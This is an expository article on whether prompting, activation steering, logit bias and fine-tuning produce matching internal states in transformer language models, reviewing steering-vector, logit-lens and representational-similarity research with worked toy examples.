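# When prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning produce the same internal state in a language model

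## Four ways to change a language model, and what counts as the same internal state

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People commonly change a trained model's behavior in four ways. A user can give it more text to work from (prompting). A researcher with access to its internals can add a vector to its intermediate values (activation steering). An engineer can raise or lower the scores of particular words just before the model picks one (logit bias). A developer can train it further (fine-tuning). Each method can make a model more likely to refuse a request, for example, and someone who sees only the refusals may be unable to tell which method produced them.

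Methods that produce similar answers may not produce similar internal states. This matters because researchers use evidence from one method to draw conclusions about another, and similar answers alone don't justify those conclusions. For example, a researcher might find a vector that makes a model refuse when added to its activations, and conclude something about how the model refuses a harmful request in plain text. Another might prompt a model to play a dishonest character and treat it as a stand-in for a model that training has made dishonest.

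### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the standard design. The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, that vector has 1,600 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it on. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, or activation, written h. Each layer does two things in order:

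h′ = h + Attention(h, and the states of all earlier tokens)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value u. To update the current token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far and divides each result by a constant. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and rescales them so that they add up to 1. These are the attention weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices.

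The MLP (multilayer perceptron) multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It works on one token at a time, so one token's state can affect another's only through attention. Everything one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. Modern models also normalise the state before each block, which rescales it to a standard size.

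After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

### What each intervention does

| Intervention | Formula | Where it acts | How it affects later tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
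| Prompt | text t becomes (p, t) or (t, p) | The input | Later tokens attend to the prompt's keys and values at every layer |
| Steering | h becomes h + αv | One or more layers, at chosen tokens | Through attention to the edited tokens, and directly wherever the researcher adds v again |
| Logit bias | logits become logits + b | After the unembedding | Only through the choice of token |
| LoRA | W becomes W + BA | Selected weight matrices | Directly, at every token |
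| Full fine-tuning | W becomes W + ΔW | Potentially every weight | Directly, at every token |

A prompt leaves the network alone and gives it more tokens to attend to. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, worked out exactly what this does inside one attention head. They were studying prefixes, which are trained vectors that stand where prompt tokens would. But their algebra only splits a weighted average into two groups, so it holds for ordinary text too:

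new head output = (1 − λ) × old head output + λ × (weighted average of the prompt's values)

Here λ is the share of the attention weight that falls on the prompt. If every token had the same score, a 10-token prompt would have λ = 0.1 with 90 tokens of other text and λ = 0.01 with 990. Real scores are far from equal and depend on the current token's query, so both λ and the weighted average change from token to token and from head to head. In general, no single vector describes what a prompt does. The formula also treats the other tokens' states as fixed. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states this limit for prefixes. The comparison with the original model's attention pattern is exact only at the lowest layer that has a prefix, because at higher layers the prefix has already changed the states that attention works on.

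In-context learning belongs under prompting. The added text consists of worked examples, and behaviour changes with no change to the weights.

Steering adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a steering coefficient α, to a model's activations. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. The method runs the model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. It then adds the scaled difference to the activations of an unrelated prompt, at only some of its token positions. With the love-minus-hate vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

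A single pair is a noisy way to find a direction, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in other ways than sentiment. Researchers soon moved to averaging over many examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the usual recipe, which collects the hidden state at the final token of each input in two contrasting datasets and subtracts the averages:

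v = (mean state on examples with the trait) − (mean state on examples without it)

This is the difference of means. Adding v with α = 1 to all the examples without the trait moves their average onto the average of the examples with the trait, but it moves each example onto its counterpart only if the trait shifts every input by the same amount. So even a vector computed directly from prompted activations reproduces those activations only on average.

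Steering also differs from prompting in how it lasts. A prompt stays in the context, whereas many implementations of steering add v again at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tried steering only the first one or five tokens, starting from the last token of the prompt, on four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Across five tasks, this often kept much of the control that constant steering gives and did less damage to general ability. It could also change how a model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open why this works. The edit may set up some lasting internal state, or it may only change the first few words, which then influence the rest of the text. For example, once a model has written "Sorry", that word makes a refusal more likely. The behavioural results fit both explanations, which have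 very different implications for whether steering resembles prompting internally.

Logit bias has the least to do with the model's internals. It adds a constant to the scores of chosen tokens, and a bias of b multiplies a token's odds against any unbiased token by e^b, so b = 2 multiplies them by about 7.4. No hidden state at the current token changes. (A vector added to the very last hidden state has the same effect as some logit bias, because the unembedding is linear.)

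Fine-tuning changes the model's weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the output for an input h shifts by BAh. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096.

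Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning and steering into one formula. Each adds a shift to the output of some linear part of the network:

shift = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Steering uses only the constant term Δb. LoRA uses only the first term, with ΔW = BA, so its shift depends on the input. At rank 1 the two come close, because the LoRA shift then always points the same way and only its size and sign vary with h. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) makes the same connection from the other side, treating an activation edit as a rank-1 LoRA update confined to a single direction. The shared formula is useful, but it says nothing about whether steering and training on the same behaviour would arrive at the same shift. That takes a measurement.

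### Three kinds of match

Two interventions have a state match if they produce the same hidden-state vectors on the same input, exactly or within a stated distance. They have a geometric match if their hidden states for a set of inputs form the same pattern, up to a stated kind of map such as a shift or a rotation. They have an output match if they produce the same next-token probabilities, or the same measured behaviour, even if the hidden states differ.

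Suppose a toy model has three-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The unembedding uses the first coordinate as the logit for "yes" and the second as the logit for "no", and ignores the third. One intervention leads to the final state (2, 1, 0) and another to (2, 1, 5). Both give logits of 2 and 1, and so a 73% probability of "yes". The outputs are identical even though the states are 5 units apart.

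If the same two vectors occur at an earlier layer, where an MLP neuron adds the third coordinate, when positive, to the second, the states become (2, 1, 0) and (2, 6, 5). The first still gives "yes" a probability of 73%, but the second gives "no" a probability of 98%. The extra 5 was harmless at the end of the network only because no remaining computation used it. At an earlier layer, every later layer can use it, and attention can carry it to every later token.

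An unembedding that ignores a whole coordinate is not strictly realistic. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) reviews a theorem about two models that give identical probabilities on every input. Their last-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided the representations and the unembedding vectors each spread over the whole space. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a couple of thousand dimensions, so the condition is easy to meet. When two interventions share one spread-out unembedding, as a prompt and a steering vector can, they produce identical probabilities only if the vectors they pass to it are identical.

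But this holds only if the probabilities are exactly equal. If the third coordinate of the toy model had a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, a difference of 5 in that coordinate would change a logit by 0.005, which no behavioural test would detect. Nielsen and colleagues prove a more general result for pairs of models with different unembeddings. They show that the gap between the models' output distributions can shrink towards zero while their representations stay fixed and unrelated by any linear map. They also found substantially dissimilar representations among image classifiers that performed about equally well. The theorem about identical outputs applies only to the last layer, so it doesn't limit earlier layers in the same way.

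### Measuring each kind

The simplest measure of how closely two states match is L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. Interpreting it requires a reference distance, such as how far apart the states for two unrelated inputs usually are. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The toy states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.41.

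Cosine similarity can mislead when all states share a large common part. Suppose the unmodified model gives (100, 0, 0), one intervention gives (100, 1, 0) and another gives (100, 0, 1). The two changed states have a cosine of 0.9999, although the interventions moved the state in perpendicular directions. Subtracting the unmodified state from each and comparing the resulting shifts is safer. In this example, the shifts have a cosine of 0.

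A prompt adds tokens that the steered run does not have, so the two runs can match only at the tokens they share, usually the last one. If they match there at the final layer, they give the same next-token probabilities. They may still diverge afterwards, because later tokens in the prompted run also attend to the prompt. A stricter question is whether any text would produce the steered state in the unmodified model, and there is a proof that in general none does.

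Measures of geometric match need many inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey dozens of them in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Three come up often:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table of the distances between every pair of inputs under each intervention, and correlates the two tables.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average state from each set and then compares the patterns of similarity between inputs. With X and Y as the two centred tables of states, one row per input, the linear version is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1.
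- Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of states as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance that is left.

Similarity measures such as RSA and CKA suit networks trained separately, where the order of the neurons is arbitrary and a rotation may not matter. They can overstate the similarity between two interventions on one model. Steering adds the same vector v to the activations for every input, so it leaves all pairwise distances unchanged at the layer where it acts. RSA on those distances and CKA therefore both give a perfect score between the steered and unsteered model there, however large v is and whatever it does to behaviour. Rotations also matter within one model, because the later layers keep their old weights and so receive a rotated state as a different input.

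The standard measure of how closely two outputs match is KL divergence. It averages the log of the ratio between the two probabilities of each token, weighting each token by its probability under the first distribution. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. In the toy model it is 0 when the two vectors are at the last layer and about 2.4 when they are before the MLP.

Behaviour scores, such as refusal rates, ratings from a judge model, and log-odds between two prepared answers, are coarser. Xu and colleagues used log-odds and found that weight edits, LoRA and steering vectors traced similar curves as their strength increased. Each curve was roughly straight at first, then bent, then levelled off. This is a real regularity in outputs but weak evidence about hidden states, because each point reduces a whole network to one number.

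Whether two methods appear to match also depends on how detailed the test is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares steering with prompting on a benchmark with three levels of detail. Steering could equal or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the finer two, so an experimenter who tested only the coarsest level might have reported a match.

The three kinds of match differ in strength. If the states match at some layer for every token that later computation uses, and the weights above that layer are the same, the outputs must match too. (Full fine-tuning usually changes those weights.) Matching outputs don't guarantee matching states, however. Klabunde and colleagues point out that outputs may agree closely only because the test inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

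### Comparing methods by what they are good for

One can also compare the methods without examining the model's internal state. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues argue in *From Weights to Activations* (ACL 2026) that steering belongs in the same family as prompting and fine-tuning. They define adaptation as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements", which makes the mechanism secondary. They rate the methods on eight criteria. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus means that they report a limitation or drawback, and a zero means that the evidence is mixed or sparse.

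| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference-based steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability: stable under small changes of input | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalization: carries over to new settings | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability: combines with other changes | + | − | + | 0 |
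| Usability | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some are debatable. For example, steering gets a plus for reliability based on test data that resemble the data used to make the vector. The comparison still suits an engineer choosing a method, but it cannot settle what we can infer about prompting from a steering experiment. Every row concerns behaviour, resource use or convenience, so two methods could have the same ratings in all eight rows even if their hidden states had little in common.

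Existing work gives reason to expect such gaps. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt's effect as a steering intervention and finds that popular steering methods do not reproduce that effect faithfully. Ostermann and colleagues, who are generally enthusiastic about steering, warn that changing a model's behaviour through its activations does not show that one has captured the underlying reasoning. For example, if a vector makes a model refuse, we still need to compare internal states to learn whether the model's ordinary refusals pass through a similar one.

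## Logit bias and steering at the last layer

Steering and logit bias coincide exactly in one place, at the very end of the network. Let n be the final hidden state after the model has normalised it one last time, and W_U the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token. If a researcher adds a steering vector v to n, the logits become

W_U(n + v) = W_U n + W_U v

The second term doesn't contain n, so its values, one per token, are the same for every input. Adding v here is therefore equivalent to applying a logit bias b = W_U v, and the two interventions give identical probabilities on every text.

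### Where the equality stops

Researchers usually add vectors to the residual stream, which puts even a last-layer vector before the final normalisation. Many current models use a version called RMSNorm. It divides the state by its root-mean-square size, r(h), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. With those constants folded into W_U, the logits are W_U h / r(h), and adding v gives

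new logits = [r(h) / r(h + v)] × old logits + W_U v / r(h + v)

The same vector acts as a different bias on different inputs, because the scale of the old logits and the size of the added bias both depend on the state h. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 100 shrinks the old logits by about 0.5%. If the state has length 10 instead, the old logits shrink by 29%, which flattens the distribution, and the added bias is about seven times larger than in the first case.

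In the other direction, most logit biases have no equivalent steering vector. Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so biases of the form W_U v span at most 4,096 of about 128,000 dimensions. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, which allows one more dimension. No vector can produce a bias with a component in the remaining dimensions, about 97% of the total. For example, raising only the logit of "To" would require a v that has the same dot product with every other token's row of W_U. In practice, a vector that raises the logit of "To" also raises those of tokens with similar rows, such as "_to" and "-to". A vector can still set the logits of a few chosen tokens as precisely as a bias can if their rows are linearly independent, but it will generally change other logits too.

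The two methods differ more when the steering vector is added at a middle layer. When the model processes a fixed text without generating any, a logit bias changes no hidden states, but a vector added at layer 10 still changes the states of later tokens through the keys and values they attend to.

### Vectors trained for mathematical reasoning

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, compared vectors at the last layer with vectors at every earlier layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each run, they inserted one vector at one layer of the frozen model and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. The original Qwen model averaged 14.3% on six maths benchmarks when it sampled its answers, and full fine-tuning raised this to 43.8%. A single vector at the last layer raised it to 29.4%, about half of the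 gain from full fine-tuning.

The last-layer steering vector acts much like a fixed bias on tokens, and most of its improvement to the model's mathematics comes from one word, "To". When Sinii and colleagues multiplied the Qwen vector by the unembedding, "To" was the top token, with a cosine similarity of 0.37. They also measured how the vector changed each token's probability on 1,000 prompts, and "To" had the largest increases, concentrated at the first generated token. A constant bias can have such a local effect because the change in a token's probability depends on its starting value. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 30% to 76%, but from 0.01% to only 0.07%.

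They then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. The unmodified model gained 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector. The gain also appeared under greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable token, so a reduction in sampling randomness can't explain it.

The result was weaker on Llama. The last-layer vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%, compared with 26.4% for full fine-tuning, and no token had a cosine similarity above 0.12 with the vector. The vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first word. Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped, and it beat the vector under greedy decoding, plausibly because the vector keeps disturbing every later token. *Label-free steering* (2026) reports that when the group's training method was reproduced on a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, "To" was again the top token at the final layer.

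Vectors at most earlier layers did better, and they worked differently. For each injection layer, Sinii and colleagues averaged the resulting change in the final hidden state, then compared the averages. On Qwen, the average shifts from all layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, while the shift from the last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest. No later layer processes a last-layer vector, so it can only promote the tokens it already points towards. A vector added at any earlier layer passes through at least one more block, which can transform it.

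Interventions can shift the last layer in similar ways without producing similar states at earlier layers. The change caused by an early vector soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. Yet on Qwen, the vectors came close to matching in output, with a vector at almost any layer before the last bringing accuracy to between 35% and 40%. The exceptions were layers 23 and 24, at about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced the lower accuracy to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, because a vector trained just after that normalisation worked about as well as its neighbours.

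### How steering strength reweights tokens

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens to token probabilities as the steering coefficient α grows. Their proofs concern a toy model with no layers or normalisation between the hidden state and the unembedding, so steering it is exactly a logit bias. For a difference-of-means vector, the bias has a simple meaning. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in contexts with the trait, minus its average in contexts without it. Then

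new p(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of p e^(αM) over all tokens)

Here is an example with three tokens:

| α | Token A (M = 2) | Token B (M = 1) | Token C (M = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

Token B's probability rises and then falls as α grows, even though the vector favours it. A token's probability increases only while its M is above the average M of the current distribution, and that average rises with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall in this way, while the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. They also prove that even mild steering increases the model's prediction error on its training data, and that the increase is roughly proportional to α² when α is near zero.

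They found the same bumps in eleven real models of up to 8 billion parameters, including when they steered middle layers. In the toy model, the tokens with the highest M dominate at large α. In real models this generally held at the final layer but failed at intermediate ones, which counts against mid-layer steering also being a token bias. Since the bumps appear in both cases, they are weak evidence about mechanism.

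Adjusting logits, like activation steering, can work best at a moderate strength. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes a method that only adjusts logits. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached 65% accuracy with a bias of 1 and 85% with a bias of 1.5, and got worse above that.

The two methods differ at very large coefficients. As a logit bias grows, all the probability eventually goes to the tokens it favours most. With steering in a transformer that has normalisation, αv outweighs the rest of the state, and the logits settle at the values for the normalised vector alone, whatever the prompt was. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under a vector for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

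### Reading a vector through the unembedding

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a state from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether the lens predicts where steering works. For each layer, Billa measured how often the lens ranked the correct next token first on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". Billa then steered with a difference-of-means vector and recorded how much the target token's probability rose.

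The main test used 24 pairs of opposed concepts, such as Europe and Asia. Across five models, the best lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens cannot find at any layer and steering cannot move. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 on the small models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but 0.84 or higher on the other three.

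The lens also helped to choose a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy and steering effect had a correlation of 0.78 across layers and five types of task. Both tend to rise towards the end of the network, and the correlation fell to 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at layer 13, the middle, changed nothing. Steering at the early layers had no effect either, although they held the information: a trained classifier could separate the two groups of prompts at every layer with over 93% accuracy.

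Billa argues that, for steering to work, multiplying the vector by the unembedding must give the target token a high score. Across three models, this score had correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect. For example, the vector for odd versus even numbers ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens and barely changed the probability of "odd".

This suggests that Billa's vectors act mostly as a token bias, but the tasks favour that result because success meant raising the probability of one particular next token. By contrast, in *Label-free steering*, the lens showed only noise over the first 61% of the network's depth for vectors trained for long answers. The single vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at Qwen's first layer still raised accuracy to 35%. Even where the lens produces words, it can give a partial picture. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied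 it to one trained vector and found a general "YES" direction, while a second tool, which splits a state into learned features, picked out partly different aspects.

### How much of a mid-layer vector's effect is a token bias

A vector added mid-network reaches the logits by two routes. The residual stream carries αv to the end unchanged, and the later layers also respond to it:

steered final state = unsteered final state + αv + R

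where R is the total change in what the later layers add. The αv term acts much like a logit bias, apart from the normalisation. R can be different for every token.

Adding the same vector after the last block isolates its direct effect on the logits. Sinii and colleagues did this with the vector they had trained one layer before the end of Qwen. Accuracy fell, and the remaining benefit was comparable to that of the last-layer vector. The rest of the gain came mainly through the last block's MLP and hardly involved attention patterns, so the vector did more than bias tokens directly, even with only one block left.

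A vector that acts through the later layers can still have a total effect close to a fixed bias. This would happen if those layers responded to it in the same way every time, so that R was constant. Each token's shift at the final layer would then have a cosine of 1 with the average shift. For vectors injected near the middle of Qwen, Sinii and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.7, so roughly half of a typical shift's squared length lies along a common direction and the other half varies with the token. This split is only a rough guide to how much of the behaviour each part causes, since some directions affect the logits far more than others.

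A more direct control replaces the vector with a matched logit bias. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* for a vector that seemed to repair a model's logic. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it, and it never answered "contradiction". For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. A difference-of-means vector at layer 13 of 16 fixed every such error when they applied it only to those problems.

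Adding a constant of 3 to the label logits, a value chosen to match the vector's effect, worked as well as the vector there and gave identical accuracies on three other reasoning benchmarks. Steering only the final label token produced full recovery, while steering only the reasoning before it produced none. When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector to problems the model already got right 99.6% of the time, accuracy dropped to 40.4% because the model answered "contradiction" to most of them.

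The position test and the drop to 40.4% are strong evidence that this vector was a label bias. The equal accuracies are weaker evidence, since any two methods that force the same label will score the same. The paper is inconsistent about steering strength. According to its text, no coefficient fixes the contradictions without causing errors on the other problems, but a table lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark for coefficients from 0.25 to 1. Layer 13 of 16 is late in the network, so the result may not extend to the middle layers.

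A stricter test of a mid-layer vector would use fixed texts. An experimenter could measure the average change in each token's logit on half of the texts, apply those averages as a constant bias on the other half, and measure the remaining KL divergence from the steered model. The experimenter could also steer only the earlier tokens of a prompt. A logit bias at those positions has no effect because the next tokens are already fixed, so any change in the answer must come through attention. Turner and colleagues edited only some positions of the prompt in their early experiments. When those positions excluded the last token, the vector's effect on the first generated token must have come through attention.

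## How the activations change when one prompt replaces another

Knowing how much hidden states vary between prompts helps us judge whether steering reproduces a prompt's states. If two prompts work equally well but produce different states, a steering vector that doesn't reproduce one prompt's states hasn't necessarily failed.

In 2026, researchers tested six models to measure the effect of changing only the prompt. They gave each model the same texts or images under two prompts, A and B, and recorded the hidden state of the last input token at every layer. In one pair, A was "What topic is this text about?" and B was "What emotion does this text express?" Three models accept only text (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). The text datasets contained 1,920 short stories, 1,440 passages in different writing styles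 and 1,247 sentences containing numbers. The image datasets contained 1,600 pictures labelled by emotion, 1,920 in different artistic styles and 1,000 everyday photographs.

The gap between A-states and B-states grew almost steadily with depth. It was largest when prompt A was unrelated to the stimulus, such as "What is the capital of France?", and smallest when both prompts were yes/no questions about the same attribute, such as joy and sadness.

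### Five maps from A-states to B-states

The researchers then looked for the simplest map that would turn A-states into B-states. They fitted five maps at each layer, using the same map for every stimulus:

| Map | Formula for the predicted B-state |
| --- | --- |
| Shift | h + (μ_B − μ_A) |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | μ_B + cQ(h − μ_A) |
| Rotation with per-axis scaling | μ_B + DQ(h − μ_A) |
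| Affine | μ_B + M(h − μ_A) |
| Nonlinear | μ_B + g(h − μ_A) |

Here h is a state under prompt A, and μ_A and μ_B are the average states under the two prompts. Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a single number, D scales each coordinate separately, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network. Each of the first three maps is a special case of the next. For example, setting Q to the identity and c to 1 turns the second map into a shift.

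The shift adds μ_B − μ_A, a difference-of-means steering vector with a coefficient of 1. No other fixed vector gives a smaller total squared error from the B-states on the data used for fitting. The first map therefore measures how much of a prompt's effect at one layer a single added vector could reproduce.

The score for each map is

R² = 1 − (squared distance from mapped A-states to B-states) / (squared distance from A-states to B-states)

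with both distances summed over stimuli. The incremental R² is the gain over the previous map. If the total squared distance is 100, the shift leaves 40 and the first rotation leaves 35, their incremental values are 0.60 and 0.05.

The researchers fitted each map on four fifths of the stimuli and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every stimulus had been in the test set. Testing on held-out stimuli matters most for the affine map, because in Llama-3-8B M has about 16.8 million entries, while the largest dataset has fewer than 2,000 stimuli. A map with that many entries could fit the training stimuli well and still fail on new ones.

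On average, the shift explained the largest share of the change. It dominated in the early layers and remained substantial later. The affine map added the second-largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while per-axis scaling and the nonlinear map added little. The order was the same for all six kinds of prompt pair, but the shift explained less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of Llama or Qwen.

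On Llama, maps fitted to paraphrases of the emotion question predicted the states for the original question almost as well as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. But when the researchers fitted the maps on stories and tested them on the writing-style passages, the shift explained much less in the deeper layers.

### Putting the mapped state back into the model

The researchers tested whether the rest of the network can use a mapped state, which R² doesn't measure. They ran a model with prompt A on a held-out stimulus, replaced the last input token's state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model generate up to 50 tokens. They scored whether the output addressed prompt B's question and whether it gave the correct answer.

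For comparison, they also patched in the true B-state, which is the vector a perfect map would produce. The result is an upper bound on what a better map can be expected to achieve with this kind of edit, though an imperfect map could still beat it on a particular stimulus by luck. Patching in the B-state differs from running the model with prompt B because all the other input tokens keep their states from prompt A, and the later layers and generated tokens attend to them.

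A shift alone often changed the model's behaviour substantially, and each more flexible map brought it closer to behaviour under prompt B. The affine map was the first to produce states with nearly the same task geometry as prompt B, where, for example, stories with the same emotion lie close together.

Part of that result is guaranteed, because a shift leaves every distance between stimuli unchanged and uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor. Neither can regroup the stimuli at the layer where it acts. Comparing per-axis scaling with the affine map is more informative. The per-axis map rotates the states and then can stretch them only along the model's own coordinate axes, whereas an affine map can stretch them in any direction. Per-axis scaling recovered some of the geometry, but the affine map recovered much more.

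The nonlinear map did best, but by a smaller margin. Its network had only 512 hidden units, fewer than the width of the states, so it couldn't represent every affine map. Its small advantage is therefore only weak evidence that little nonlinear change remains.

Examples from LLaVA-OneVision show what a shift can miss. Prompt A asked whether there were people in a photograph, prompt B asked how many, and the activations were edited at layer 22 of 28. The shift produced the same answer as the true B-state on four of seven example photographs. On the other three, the model still answered "no" for two photographs without people, and answered "two" where the true B-state led to "10". The affine map produced the same answer as the true B-state on all seven.

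The difference was clearer when prompt A was "What is 2+2?", where the shift produced "two" for six of the seven photographs. A rotation with uniform scaling was enough to make the answers depend on the photograph, and they matched the true B-state's answers where those were "five" or zero. Seven photographs are only an illustration, but they suggest that a fixed vector can switch the model to a new question without supplying what the model needs to answer it for a particular input.

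### Explained variance and recovered behaviour

A map can explain nearly all of the change in a state and still omit the information needed for the answer. Suppose the second coordinate of a state stores a story's emotion, e, which is +1 for joy and −1 for sadness, and the later layers read the answer from the third coordinate. Under prompt A the state is (0, e, 0), and under prompt B it is (10, e, e). With equal numbers of joyful and sad stories, the best constant shift adds (10, 0, 0) and explains 100/101 of the squared change, or 99%. But the third coordinate is still zero, so the model's answers are no better than chance. Adding a matrix that copies the second coordinate into the third explains the remaining 1% and makes every answer correct.

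The shift scores well here because R² includes the large displacement that all the stories share. That displacement might determine which question the model answers, or it might reflect something that doesn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the prompt.

This kind of gap exists in real models. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied how next-token prediction depends on different directions in the hidden state. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions carry 90% of the variance across ordinary text, yet removing the variation along them cost almost nothing. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance preserved 99% of the total but raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error. A model that chose evenly among 29 tokens would have a perplexity of 29.)

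Quemy also shifted final-layer states by a fixed distance, 5% of their typical length, and measured the resulting change in the output as KL divergence. The divergence was 0.12 on average for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the model's predictions. The pattern isn't universal. Pythia and Qwen models spread their final-layer variance over many more directions, and their highest-variance directions overlapped more with those that mattered for prediction.

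A difference-of-means steering vector can reproduce most of a prompt's average effect on the activations but leave out the part of the effect that depends on the input. Later layers may supply some of that part, since they respond to the vector differently on different inputs. An edit can also vary with the input, as in *Steer Like the LLM*, where the steering strength changes from token to token to imitate a prompt.

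### Instructions and examples for the same task

Prompts A and B contained different requests, so the states were bound to differ somewhat. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of prompting for the same task. One is an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and the other is a set of ten worked examples.

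They compared the prompts through function vectors, which Eric Todd and other researchers had introduced for worked examples. A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs that makes a model perform a task when added to its activations, even if the prompt doesn't specify the task. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
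2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Choose the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks. The sum of their average outputs on one task is the function vector for that task.

To build instruction vectors, Davidson and colleagues replaced the shuffled examples in step 2 with uninformative text (random tokens, Wikipedia passages or instructions for a different task). They tested 12 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 50 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals and translations. They added each vector about a third of the way through the network. In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50%.

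Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about equally well with both kinds of prompt, averaging 84.6% accuracy with ten examples and 85.1% with good instructions. But only 4 of its top 20 heads were the same for both, compared with 7 in the Llama-3.2-3B models. Two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is well above chance but still small. Even in the shared heads, instructions and examples produced less similar outputs than short and long instructions did.

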